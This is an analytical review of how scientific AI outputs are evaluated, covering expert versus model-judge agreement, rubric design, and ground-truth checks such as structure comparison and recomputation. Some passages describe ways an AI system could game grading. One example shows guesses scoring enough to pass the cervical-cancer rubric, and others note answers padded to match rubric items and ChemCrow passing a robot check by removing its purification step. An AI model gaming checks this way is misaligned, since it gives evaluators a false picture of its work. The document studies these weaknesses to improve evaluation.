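The largest comparison of scientists and model judges comes from James Evans's group at the University of Chicago. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. From each preprint, a model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded cases where the puzzle gave away the authors' answer, then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

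Each participating author received five of these hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the idea. About 6% of the invited scientists took part, 6,749 in all. A comprehension test and quality checks left 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 of them. Participants and non-participants were similar in age, publications, citations and prior use of AI.

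Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research then rated the same ideas with the same rubric. Bao and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the scientists' using the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. No model exceeded 0.35 on any dimension. Squaring 0.35 gives about 0.12, so even the best model's ratings account for only about an eighth of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

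Part of the problem was that the language-model judges rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale, while the scientists often gave very high and very low scores. Encouraging the judges to use the extremes increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

Two other remedies did little. Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers, came closest to the scientists but did not exceed 0.35. The researchers also tried personas, showing the judges each scientist's own ideas. This helped the other two judges slightly. It made no significant difference to Deep Research overall, and lowered its accuracy on novelty when the literature and the scientist's ideas implied different views of what was new.

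A low correlation is partly inevitable, because some scientists are harsher than others and a judge can't identify which. A fairer test is to have the judge predict which of two ideas the same scientist rated higher. When the judges compared the two ideas directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, swapping the order of the ideas or rewording the question could change the verdict.

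Bao and colleagues did better by training a judge on the scientists' ratings. They started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, and turned it into a reward model, which gives each idea a numerical score instead of a written opinion. The scores predict preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that the scientist prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

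If two ideas have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the model so that the idea the scientist preferred scores higher, with a larger lead when the scientist's ratings were further apart. On new pairs in biology and social science, which had plenty of training data, the trained models picked the preferred idea 62% to 69% of the time.

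For comparison, the researchers calculated from conference peer reviews that reviewers agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better. But different people usually review the two papers, so this figure mixes real disagreement with differences in harshness. The researchers treat it as a minimum that a reliable model should beat. No one knows how well two experts would agree on the hypotheses in the study, since only one expert, who wrote the original paper, rated each one.

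*LitReview Arena* (2026) reports a similar result for a task closer to everyday scientific work. Experts compared anonymized literature reviews on topics they knew and produced about 3,000 judgments. Existing model judges had a rank correlation of about 0.47 with the experts, and did worst on criteria such as structure and suggestions for research. A judge calibrated on the experts' preferences reached 0.78 and agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with one another.

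Both results support grading by experts, because prompting a general-purpose model was not enough and the improvement came from expert judgments. They also weaken the case for it, because a model trained on several thousand of those judgments may be able to grade similar work in the experts' place, at least until the field's standards change.

The ratings in the Chicago study also differ considerably from the grading of tool-augmented outputs, because the scientists rated ideas rather than computed results. They had no yields to recalculate, code to run or tool records to inspect. Both the ideas and the language-model judges came from models released in 2025 or earlier. The study shows that those judges were poor at predicting which ideas a scientist would value, but it provides very little evidence about whether a current model can spot a wrong reagent.

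### Taste and error

Someone who favors model judges can accept nearly all of these numbers and still object to the conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about taste and importance, and a grader can differ from an expert on those without being wrong.

Data from Bao and colleagues support this objection. The scientists favored ideas that resembled their own. They rated an idea about a third of a point higher for probability and a third of a point lower for novelty when it was 0.1 closer to their own hypothesis, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. That is reasonable up to a point, since they have studied the question and may well be right. But they were also more willing to adopt familiar ideas than their quality ratings would predict. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the models' ideas, although they rated those ideas no lower for quality. A judge that doesn't share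 these preferences can therefore disagree with the scientists without having misjudged the science.

The gap between experts and models can also disappear when the experts have no personal stake in the work. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI compared pairs of reports by automated research systems. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and the participants came from an online recruitment platform, so probably few of them knew the topics as well as an author knows her own paper. Still, anyone arguing that experts must do the grading has to specify how much expertise they need.

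Models may also be better at judging technical points than importance. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) covers a trial in which a conference added AI-written reports to its review process. In 5,834 survey responses, participants often preferred these reports for their technical accuracy. Readers can misjudge which report is more accurate, but the result suggests that models can find technical faults too.

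The objection doesn't apply to every case. Whether carbohydrates alone raise a particular risk is a question of fact, and the missing nitrogen in the paracetamol recipe that GPT-4 graded above ChemCrow's was a factual error. Concluding from a few failed signals that none can work is bad reasoning by any standard. Sometimes an evaluator also wants to measure experts' taste. If the question is whether chemists would use a tool's suggestions, a judge that can't predict their preferences is no use, even if its own are defensible.

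Grading is more informative when experts rate correctness and significance separately, because the ratings then distinguish a true but trivial criticism from a false one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual comments by human and AI reviewers on papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged whether each comment was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

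One dimension of the Chicago ratings, the probability that a hypothesis is true, has a right answer that nobody yet knows. As researchers test the hypotheses, they could check whether the scientists or the model judges were closer to it.

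## The case for model judges with expert-written rubrics

Experts can't read everything that a modern benchmark produces. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models 30 times on each of 60 research questions, producing 16,200 answers. People who favor model judges would have an expert write down once what a good answer to each question must contain, then have a model apply that list to any number of answers.

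Supporters of this approach also think that, with a rubric, judging a task is much easier than doing it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) gave the grader a rubric that the model writing the research plans could not see. They call the grader's advantage a "generator-verifier gap". For example, a judge that could not plan a synthesis can still detect that a plan leaves out an ingredient listed in the rubric.

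Supporters of rubrics also want to grade more than the final result. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives the example of an answer that reaches the right conclusion but overlooks an important limitation of the assay. An answer key would pass it, but a rubric can deduct points for the omission. A rubric can also give credit for good reasoning that ends in a wrong number.

### Building a rubric

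Suppose that a chemist had written this rubric for the paracetamol task in the ChemCrow study, where the judge preferred GPT-4's unworkable recipe:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Makes paracetamol from 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride | +6 |
| Gives a price for every ingredient | +4 |
| Uses phenol as the starting material | −5 |

A common scoring rule, which Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, build into their grading software, is:

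score = (points earned − penalties) / total positive points, with negative results set to 0

ChemCrow found no price for acetic anhydride, so it gets 6 of 10 points, or 0.6. GPT-4's answer gets 4 points for its approximate prices and loses 5 for the phenol, so its total is negative and it scores 0. ChemCrow now correctly ranks above GPT-4, and the judge only had to recognize the names of the ingredients.

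With a pass threshold of 70%, ChemCrow's answer fails, but it would pass if the chemist had split the points 7 and 3 instead of 6 and 4. The weights and threshold are expert opinions too, and people tend to scrutinize them less than the criteria.

Liu, Ho and colleagues asked the rubric writers for *LifeSciBench*, a life-science benchmark that OpenAI released in June 2026, to make each criterion concrete, test one thing at a time, and avoid counting the same requirement twice. A judge should also be able to answer yes or no to each criterion from the response alone. One task asks for a plan to join pieces of DNA, with each joint taking two bases from the end of one piece and two from the start of the next. One piece ends in AA and the next begins with GC, so an answer earns 2.5 points for giving the joint as AAGC. A judge needs almost no knowledge of cloning to check that answer, although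 working it out takes some.

Numerical criteria need a tolerance, because two correct analyses may round differently or use slightly different settings. For *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about fusion research at Los Alamos National Laboratory. For a numerical answer, 55% of the credit depends on the value, 15% on units and dimensions, 20% on the method and 10% on assumptions and uncertainty. Their checks must also accept equivalent forms of an expression, such as ln(a/b) and −ln(b/a).

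Rubrics can handle serious errors with weights or score caps. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights from −5 to +5 and treats criteria with a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction as mandatory. Radha and colleagues instead cap the score at 40% for an answer with a critical physics error, even if the final number is right, and at 70% for a correct value with an invalid derivation. A cap seems better suited to fatal errors, since points earned elsewhere can't raise the score above it.

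Other experts then review the rubric. In FrontierScience, each research question went through at least two independent reviews and a final review of the whole set. Liu and colleagues required at least two rounds of expert review and a rubric based on either a verifiable answer or 90% agreement among experts in the field.

A judge can score each criterion separately or all criteria together. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate model call for each criterion, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the next, and they let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The FrontierScience judge reads the whole rubric at once and returns a single total. It is instructed to treat the rubric as the gold standard, even where the rubric seems wrong. This leaves the criteria to the experts, but a mistake in a rubric then affects the grade of every answer to that question.

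### FrontierScience and LifeSciBench

The research questions in FrontierScience come from 45 scientists, who designed each one to take a specialist at least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades each answer against a ten-point rubric, and a score of seven or more counts as a success. The best model tested, GPT-5.2 from late 2025, succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 77% on a companion set of olympiad problems with short answers.

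Wang and colleagues told the question writers to keep the difference between human and model grading within half a point, which hardly matters to an average but can separate a 6.5 from a 7. They report that the model's judgments did not meaningfully differ from human ones, but give no agreement statistics.

LifeSciBench contains 750 tasks and 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task, contributed by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. Another 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and over 96% agreed that they were realistic, scientifically grounded and useful for evaluation.

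These endorsements apply only to the tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a separate check of the grader, in which independent experts scored a sample of model responses with the same rubrics. They write that they report the correlation between expert and automated scores, the average error, the agreement on passes and failures, and the patterns of disagreement. The paper omits all of these results, as well as the name of the grading model and the size of the sample. The rubrics may well be excellent, but nobody outside the project can tell how accurately the grader applied them.

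LifeSciBench has two headline measures, and they give quite different impressions:

| Model | Average score | Pass rate at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's own life-science model. Its average score is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, while its pass rate is 40% higher.

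A model can average 0.576 and still fail most tasks because failed answers earn partial credit. If the 36.1% of answers that passed average 0.85, they contribute 0.361 × 0.85 = 0.307 to the overall average. The remaining 0.269 must come from the 63.9% that failed, so those answers average 0.42. Passing answers must average between 0.7 and 1, so the failing ones must average between 0.34 and 0.51.

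On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least 50% of the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Its pass rates were lowest on tasks that required exact answers, at 14.8% for numeric tasks and 24.0% for those that called for a sequence or structure. OpenAI notes that small differences in calculation or formatting may explain part of these low rates, but also that scientists often need such outputs to be exact.

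### A cervical-cancer task

One published example shows what partial credit can reward. The user supplies data on gene activity at many spots across a slice of a cervical tumor. The model must group the spots into four clusters, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. It must also report how common each recommended target is inside and outside the tumor, and two related statistics.

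The printed rubric adds up to 76 points:

| The answer states that | Points |
|---|---|
| Two clusters are tumor | 10 |
| There is no immune cluster | 10 |
| One cluster is cancer-associated fibroblasts and one is stroma (supporting tissue) | 10 |
| F3, TROP2, HER2, NECTIN4 and HER3 are potential targets | 15 |
| F3 has certain values on four statistics | 6 |
| NECTIN4 and HER3 are potential targets for this patient | 10 |
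| Enfortumab vedotin and patritumab deruxtecan are possible drugs | 12 |
| Checkpoint inhibitors (a type of immunotherapy) may work poorly without an immune cluster | 3 |

An answer could earn 37 of these 76 points, a score of 0.49, just by naming the right targets and drugs, without opening the data files. A system that did equally well on every task would average slightly more than GPT-5.4 but never pass, because passing this task requires 53.2 points.

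The threshold therefore works well against a bare list, but a few lucky guesses would get an answer past it. Claiming that there is no immune cluster and adding the warning about checkpoint inhibitors would bring the list to 50 points. Also saying that two of the clusters are tumor would bring it to 60, which passes.

However, the full rubric is stricter than the printed one. Liu and colleagues mention further criteria on the statistics for each target. F3's statistics are worth 6 points, and if the other four targets carry the same, the full rubric comes to exactly 100. The results would then be:

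| Answer | Points | Score out of 76 | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only names targets and drugs | 37 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Also claims no immune cluster and adds the warning | 50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Also says two clusters are tumor | 60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Also labels the other two clusters correctly | 70 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Guessing is much harder on the 100-point version, but the last answer still narrowly passes even though it includes none of the statistics the user requested.

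A model that relies on general knowledge would also need some luck to name the right drugs. It might well recommend tisotumab vedotin, an approved drug for cervical cancer that targets F3. But in this patient's data, F3 also appears in 80–90% of the spots outside the tumor, and the rubric gives no points for recommending it. A model that listed all five targets but recommended F3 would get only 15 points. However, the printed rubric doesn't penalize naming too many targets, so a model could recommend several and get the points for the right ones.

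The judge can't distinguish a guess from an analysis here because the benchmark's criteria are designed to be applied using only the response.

### Agreement on single criteria

Since the total depends on many small decisions, the most direct test of a model judge is how often it agrees with experts on a single criterion. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, published one of the most recent tests in October 2026. Their benchmark has 50 physics tasks, each with 20 half-point criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the work. These results are from Mao and colleagues and three of the studies above:

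| Study | Graders compared | Decision | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Physicists and a model judge | Selected criteria | 81.8% |
| Mao and colleagues | Physicists and a model judge | Criteria essential to the conclusion | 75.9% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Human graders and a model judge | Criteria for college chemistry answers | 78.0% |
| Radha and colleagues | Three model judges, in pairs | Rubric points | 59.8–76.0% |
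| Radha and colleagues | Three model judges, in pairs | Critical errors | 82.0–87.8% |
| Goel and colleagues | Machine-learning experts and three model judges | Criteria for research plans | 39–59% |

In the physics study, five physicists reviewed 200 decisions and reached a verdict on 192. They saw the relevant evidence and a list of acceptable alternative routes. The researchers chose criteria for their scientific importance, so the 81.8% agreement is not an estimate for the whole rubric, and easier criteria might show higher agreement. The lower agreement on essential criteria is more worrying, although that figure rests on only 79 decisions. The study doesn't show how often two physicists would agree with each other.

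Radha and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra as judges. They took the median of the three scores and counted an error as critical only if at least two judges flagged it. In one case, Mistral gave full marks to an answer that the other two capped at 40% for a critical error, and taking the median corrected Mistral's mistake. The judges also agreed on the top three models, so they can evidently rank systems consistently even when they disagree about many individual points.

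The researchers then checked 30 judgments themselves, covering ten questions and all three judges, and agreed with every one. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even 30 independent checks without an error would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and these checks were not fully independent because they shared ten questions. The researchers' complete agreement is also hard to reconcile with the judges' disagreements, because unless the judges happened to agree on all ten questions, the researchers must have accepted different scores for the same answer.

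Goel and colleagues give the most detail on how agreement between model judges and experts varies by criterion. Three experts compared two machine-learning research plans for each of 100 goals, and model judges made the same comparisons. The judges agreed with the experts' majority 78–84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% on which was clearer to execute.

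The experts favored one model's plans 77% of the time on requirements but were more evenly split on clarity, so more of the judges' agreement with them on requirements could be chance. GPT-5's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.33 for both. The judges may therefore be no better at objective questions than at subjective ones.

The judges' agreement with one another is better evidence for the pattern. Their kappas were 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan fully handled a criterion, and about 0.35 or less on whether its rationale was convincing or whether it had overlooked flaws. Rao and Callison-Burch found something similar when two judges graded reports by AI research systems. The judges disagreed on 28% of criteria that called for critical analysis and on only 14–15% of those about listing items or covering them in depth.

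The figures in the last row of the table are low mostly because the judges were stricter than the experts. When the experts marked a criterion as unmet, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but when the experts marked it as met, the judges agreed only 22–49% of the time. If the experts were right, the judges had a very low false-pass rate and poor sensitivity. But the two groups applied different standards. The judges had instructions to fail a criterion if that part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, while the experts tended to pass it if the plan addressed it even imperfectly.

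### Wording and partial credit

If much of the disagreement comes from how graders interpret a criterion, better wording should help. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 101 research requests with 2,593 criteria. Their "experts" had strong backgrounds in science or engineering but were not specialists in each topic. The researchers measured how well the judge matched the humans using macro F1, which averages the scores for each possible verdict and runs from 0 to 1.

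With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and yes-or-no verdicts, they found:

| Version of the criteria | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.70–0.73 |
| Short examples added | 0.72–0.76 |
| Rewritten and expanded by a language model | 0.51–0.56 |

The examples were brief, such as the name of a study or policy that would satisfy the criterion, and they helped a little. Rao and Callison-Burch also got a small gain from examples, but theirs were complete student answers with the correct verdicts. Five of those raised agreement on college chemistry from 78.0% to 80.7%.

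Automatic rewriting does much more damage. Sharma and colleagues think the longer versions changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. If the human graders used the original wording, the judge was in effect applying slightly different criteria.

Models can still help write rubrics. Goel and colleagues had a model extract criteria from published papers, and experts rated 84% of them as necessary for a good plan. Mao and colleagues also used models to draft rubrics under expert supervision. The risk seems to come from changing the text after an expert has approved it.

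Agreement was also lower when graders could mark a criterion as partly satisfied, with a macro F1 of 0.53–0.57, compared with 0.72–0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts. Some of that difference arises because it is harder to match on three options than on two. If a human chooses "partly" and the judge chooses "no", they disagree on the three-way scale, but the two-way version counts both as "no".

Partial credit brought little benefit here. It raised the three systems' scores by six to eight percentage points but left their order unchanged. Several FrontierScience criteria award half a point for an incomplete explanation, and splitting these into separate yes-or-no criteria would probably make them easier to grade consistently.

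### What a rubric can miss

Rubrics give models an incentive to say more. An answer that mentions twenty things will satisfy more criteria than one that mentions five, and it loses no points for the irrelevant ones unless the rubric penalizes them. When Goel and colleagues trained a model on rubric scores, its plans became much longer, and the researchers had to impose a limit of 750 words. Sharma and colleagues found modest correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of their three systems. Longer reports may contain more useful information, so these correlations don't prove padding.

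Supporters of rubrics can reasonably reply that a rubric can penalize wrong or superfluous claims and give more weight to results that require the analysis, and that evaluators can report pass rates as well as averages. All three changes would improve the cervical-cancer rubric.

Valid alternatives are harder for a rubric to handle. The paracetamol rubric above deducts 5 points for starting from phenol, but one industrial process does start from phenol and acetic anhydride. It makes a ketone, adds the missing nitrogen with hydroxylamine, and then rearranges the product into paracetamol. GPT-4's answer was still wrong, because it had no step that added the nitrogen. But a correct description of the industrial process would get at most 4 points for its prices, lose 5 for the phenol, and score 0.

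The chemist could replace the first criterion with "the final step produces paracetamol" and drop the penalty. This would accept every valid route, but the judge would now need to know enough chemistry to recognize one.

Rubrics taken from finished research are especially likely to miss valid alternatives. One of Goel and colleagues' tasks is to propose a way to improve the documentation that models read when they use software tools. The rubric requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, although nothing in the task calls for one. This method was presumably the original paper's solution, and a plan with a better idea would lose that rubric point.

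Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by restricting the task, as Liu and colleagues did when they fixed how the DNA pieces must join. They can also list acceptable alternatives, as Mao and colleagues did for their physicists. But restrictions make the task less like research, and a list of alternatives covers only the ones somebody thought of.

Adding up points can also hide whether the work as a whole succeeded. To test this, Mao and colleagues separately rated whether each attempt had fully answered the research question. Of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10, 83 (36.2%) had not. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.5 on a task about how a laser frees electrons from atoms. It explained the main effect correctly, but its own calculations suggested that its approximation might fail in strong fields, and it never resolved the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.5 on the same task after describing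 curves as falling when its own data showed them rising. The scores clearly separate the two attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost only half a point even though its answer was incomplete.

The 36.2% figure is less certain than it looks, because the same judge made both kinds of rating and the physicists checked only individual criteria. Even so, a rubric should make any indispensable requirement a condition for passing, so that other points can't compensate for failing it.

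Changing how a rubric allocates points won't earn credit for a discovery that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FrontierScience tests reasoning about a well-defined problem more than the ability to propose new directions. A rubric written in advance would probably have had no criterion for the minor finding that interested the experts in the rejected paper on personas. Broader criteria, like the eight general dimensions in K-Bench, would leave room for such a finding, but applying them again depends on the judge's own expertise.

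Benchmark designers could find many of these gaps fairly cheaply by asking experts to grade a small sample of answers without the rubric, then comparing their verdicts with the rubric-based grades. An answer that the experts like but that fails under the rubric may be a valid alternative, while one that passes but that they find useless may have earned its points just by mentioning items on the rubric.

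## The case for checking results against ground truth

Experts and model judges can both be wrong about a structure or a yield. The main advantage of ground-truth checks is that a calculation or measurement can often settle the question without relying on either. A program also gives the same output the same grade every time, and fluent prose doesn't affect that grade. If the program contains a mistake, evaluators can fix it and regrade the old outputs.

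Quick, inexpensive checks also help research itself. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems have improved bounds on problems open for decades in mathematics and program search, where testing a candidate takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The available checks therefore range from a line of code to months of laboratory work, and they prove very different things.

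### Format, units and atoms

The weakest check tests only whether an output is usable, so a wrong number passes as long as the file opens, the required fields are there, and the units fit the quantity, such as meters for a length.

ChemCrow faced a check of this kind when it sent synthesis plans to a robot. The robot's software rejected some plans with messages such as "not enough solvent", and Bran and colleagues had ChemCrow revise each plan until the software accepted it. Acceptance meant that the robot could carry out the steps, but they might still fail to make the compound. An agent that can keep trying may also satisfy a check in an unhelpful way. ChemCrow, for example, made its DEET plan valid by removing the purification step.

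Counting atoms is a slightly stronger check. It would have rejected GPT-4's nitrogen-free recipe for paracetamol and accepted the industrial route from phenol, which the example rubric above scores at 0. But counting atoms doesn't check how they are joined. If the acetyl group attached to the oxygen of 4-aminophenol instead of the nitrogen, the product would have the same atoms as paracetamol but be a different compound.

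### Equivalent structures

A structure check compares the molecules themselves. CCO and OCC both describe ethanol, read from opposite ends. A program can turn each string into a network of atoms and bonds and then compare the networks. With CCO as the reference answer, the checks give:

| Answer | Valid string | Same atoms | Same text | Same molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC (ethanol) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
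| COC (dimethyl ether) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CC=O (acetaldehyde) | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the last column is right in all three cases. A structure check can still pass the wrong mirror-image form if the program ignores stereochemistry, and the check repeats any mistake in the answer key. It also doesn't work for requests with many good answers, such as "propose a catalyst".

*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that splits competition-level chemistry problems into chains of subquestions, each with its own rubric. A program checks structures, equations and computed values, while GPT-5.6 Sol grades explanations of mechanisms and experimental reasoning. For each rubric point, the model gives a verdict, the evidence for it and a confidence level. People review low-confidence verdicts and borderline cases.

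It seems wise not to have the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the structures. It was also one of the seven models tested, and it earned the lowest score on whole problems with images, 23.2% of the points. The human review is less reassuring, because it won't catch mistakes that the judge makes confidently. GPT-4, for example, expressed no doubt when it praised the unworkable Takemoto route. The models in this test had no tools, but the same grading would work for tool-augmented outputs.

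### Numbers within a tolerance

HEPTABench, also from October 2026, relies on programs for all its grading. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, test agents on calculations in high-energy physics. In one set of eight tasks, the agent works out how fast invented particles decay. The masses and interaction strengths are deliberately awkward numbers, and the agent usually has to give both a value and a formula. One reference answer is:

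decay rate = (y² × M / 8π) × (1 − 4m²/M²)^(3/2) = 23.46 GeV

Here M is the mass of the decaying particle (1,240 GeV), m is the mass of each of the two particles it turns into (320 GeV), and y is the interaction strength (0.87). Physicists give decay rates in units of energy.

An answer earns 0.04 points if the value is within half a decade of the reference (a factor of about 3.2), another 0.06 if it is within 10%, and another 0.08 if it is within 1%. The formula earns 0.14 if it matches the reference at a fixed set of test values, however the agent has arranged the terms. Some possible answers would score as follows:

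| Answer | Value | Points out of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23.46 | 0.32 |
| Correct formula, slip in the arithmetic | 22.0 | 0.24 |
| Correct value, wrong formula | 23.46 | 0.18 |
| Exponent of 1/2 instead of 3/2 | 31.99 | 0.04 |

The wrong exponent is an easy mistake to make, because it is the right one for a closely related interaction.

Asking for the formula as well as the value caught failures that comparing values alone would have missed. In 164 cases that required a formula, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave a value within 1% of the reference, but in eight of them the formula failed. The formula check doesn't distinguish between a misunderstanding of the physics and a formula that the model wrote down badly.

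HEPTABench also has a much longer task. The agent must estimate how many decays of a hypothetical particle a detector near a collider would record, for a range of masses and interaction strengths. Few answers to such a question are simply right or wrong, so the credit depends on distance:

D = median of |log₁₀(submitted value / reference value)|

credit = 10^(−D)

A typical error of a factor of 2 gives a credit of 0.5, and a factor of 10 gives 0.1, whether the values are too high or too low. The median keeps a few stray values from ruining the score, but it also means that 23 of the 48 values in the main comparison could be wildly wrong without much effect on D. Separate checks on the edges of the region the detector could explore would probably catch some of those errors.

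Menzo and colleagues ran four agent systems five times each with general coding tools, and five times each with specialized physics tools added. With a pass threshold of 0.9, 3 of 20 runs passed without the physics tools and all 20 passed with them. If passing instead required all three main results to be within a factor of 1.5, 6 runs would pass without the physics tools and 20 with them. Scoring only the edges of the region reverses the result for GPT-5.6, which averaged 0.836 without the physics tools and 0.808 with them. The weights and tolerances therefore affect the results, as they do with rubrics, but anyone who disagrees with them can change them and recompute the scores.

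Benchmark designers must also decide whether a wrong early step should cost the agent credit for later ones. In HEPTABench, a designer can make any stage a "gate":

score = sum of (weight × credit) over stages whose earlier gates all passed / total weight

In a calculation with three equally weighted stages, an agent that gets only the first wrong scores 0 if that stage is a gate and 0.67 if it isn't. A gate makes sense when a wrong intermediate value is very unlikely to lead to a correct final one, because an agent that still gets the final value right may have guessed or made two errors that cancel. It is too harsh when the later results don't depend on the mistake. In both sets of tasks, Menzo and colleagues used a single gate, which requires valid answer files.

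Guo and colleagues measure the effect of early mistakes by running each chain of subquestions twice, once with the model's own earlier answers and once with the correct result of the preceding step. With images, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.4% using its own answers and 64.9% using the correct results.

### Recomputation and shared error

All these comparisons depend on the reference being right. The best way to test the reference is to compute it again by a different method. Menzo and colleagues compared the formula for the 23.46 GeV decay with a separate numerical calculation, and the two agreed to better than 10⁻¹⁰. Evaluators can recompute an agent's results in the same way. Recomputing catches arithmetic mistakes, bugs and invented numbers, but not errors that both calculations share, such as a wrong input or a bad assumption.

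Rerunning a calculation is not the same as recomputing it independently. In the detector task, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 each made five runs with the physics tools. For the lightest particle, all ten runs put the lower edge of the region between 10.6 and 10.7 millionths, while the reference value was 8.62. The runs agreed to about 1% but were all more than 20% too high. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same tools, and its median was 8.62. Menzo and colleagues acknowledge that the physics tools and the reference calculation share some of their code history, so close agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

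Shared error is a particular problem for synthesis planning. If a planning tool overestimates the chance that a reaction works, it will tend to propose routes that use that reaction. Asking the same tool whether the route is sound just returns the same overestimate. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed routes are wrong:

- An independent check that detects 90% of wrong routes misses 2.
- The original tool, asked again, misses all 20.
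- A second tool that has the same blind spot for 10 of the wrong routes, and detects 90% of the others, misses 11.

The third case is probably common, since chemistry tools are often trained on the same published reactions. Bran and colleagues concede that nobody should expect ChemCrow to outperform the route planners it relies on.

### Simulated data

Evaluators who generate the data themselves know the right answer exactly. They can hide an effect in a simulated dataset, or leave it out, and see what the agent reports. This catches an analysis that runs without errors but reaches a plausible, false conclusion, whereas recomputing the analysis might only repeat the mistake. SciGym and GeneBench-Pro, the simulated biological systems mentioned earlier, work this way.

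A method may pass a ground-truth check only because the simulation is simple. The HEPTABench detector task leaves out magnetic fields, background events and detector inefficiency. An agent can get full marks without knowing how to handle them, but a physicist planning a real search would have to deal with all three.

### ChemCrow in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment is the strongest check because the software's prediction doesn't affect how the chemicals react, but someone still has to measure and interpret the result.

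The robot ran ChemCrow's plans for DEET and three thiourea catalysts. Bran and colleagues then analyzed a sample from each reaction with a mass spectrometer, looking for the mass of the product plus one proton. The last column here follows from the molecular formulas:

| Compound | Published expected mass | Mass found | Expected mass from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | 192 | 192.14 | 192.14 |
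| Schreiner's catalyst | 501 | 501.02 | 501.03 |
| Ricci's catalyst | 421 | 421.08 | 421.08 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 413 | 413.14 | 414.14 |

The published figures match in all four cases, but both figures for Takemoto's catalyst are off by one because they fit the molecule without the added proton. This is probably a reporting error, since 413.14 is exactly the mass of the neutral molecule. It is also a small example of shared error, because a program that compared the two published numbers would not detect it.

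A mass match is good evidence that the ingredients have combined as intended. The two ingredients of Takemoto's catalyst have masses of about 142 and 271, so a signal at 413 or 414 is hard to explain if they haven't joined. But a match doesn't show how the atoms are arranged. DEET with its methyl group elsewhere on the ring would have the same mass, although the choice of starting material makes that unlikely. A match also doesn't show how much product formed. The samples of the three catalysts came straight from the reaction mixture, and a reaction that converted only a small part of its ingredients could give a signal at the same mass.

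The evidence is better for the fifth compound, a new chromophore (a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths). The researchers purified it and also recorded its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which shows the surroundings of individual atoms. The hydrogen signals account for all 23 hydrogen atoms. But a strict automatic check of the mass, with a tolerance of 0.1, would have wrongly rejected the compound, because the published expected mass is 422.52 and the measured mass is 422.14. The expected figure averages over the natural isotopes of each element, while the measured one is for molecules made of the most common isotopes. The expected mass of those molecules is also 422.14.

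The user had asked for a chromophore that absorbs most strongly at 369 nanometers. ChemCrow trained a statistical model on a dataset of 20,247 combinations of chromophore and solvent, and the model's typical error was 37 nanometers. The researchers made one of 35 candidate molecules, and it absorbed at 336 nanometers, 33 below the target.

The miss of 33 nanometers is consistent with the model's stated accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the model helped. Any result between 332 and 406 nanometers would have been within the model's typical error of the target. The three most similar molecules in the training data absorbed at 347, 351 and 415 nanometers, so a chemist who picked a similar molecule might have come about as close. Making a few other candidates, chosen at random, would have shown how often a random choice comes as close.

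### The A-Lab dispute

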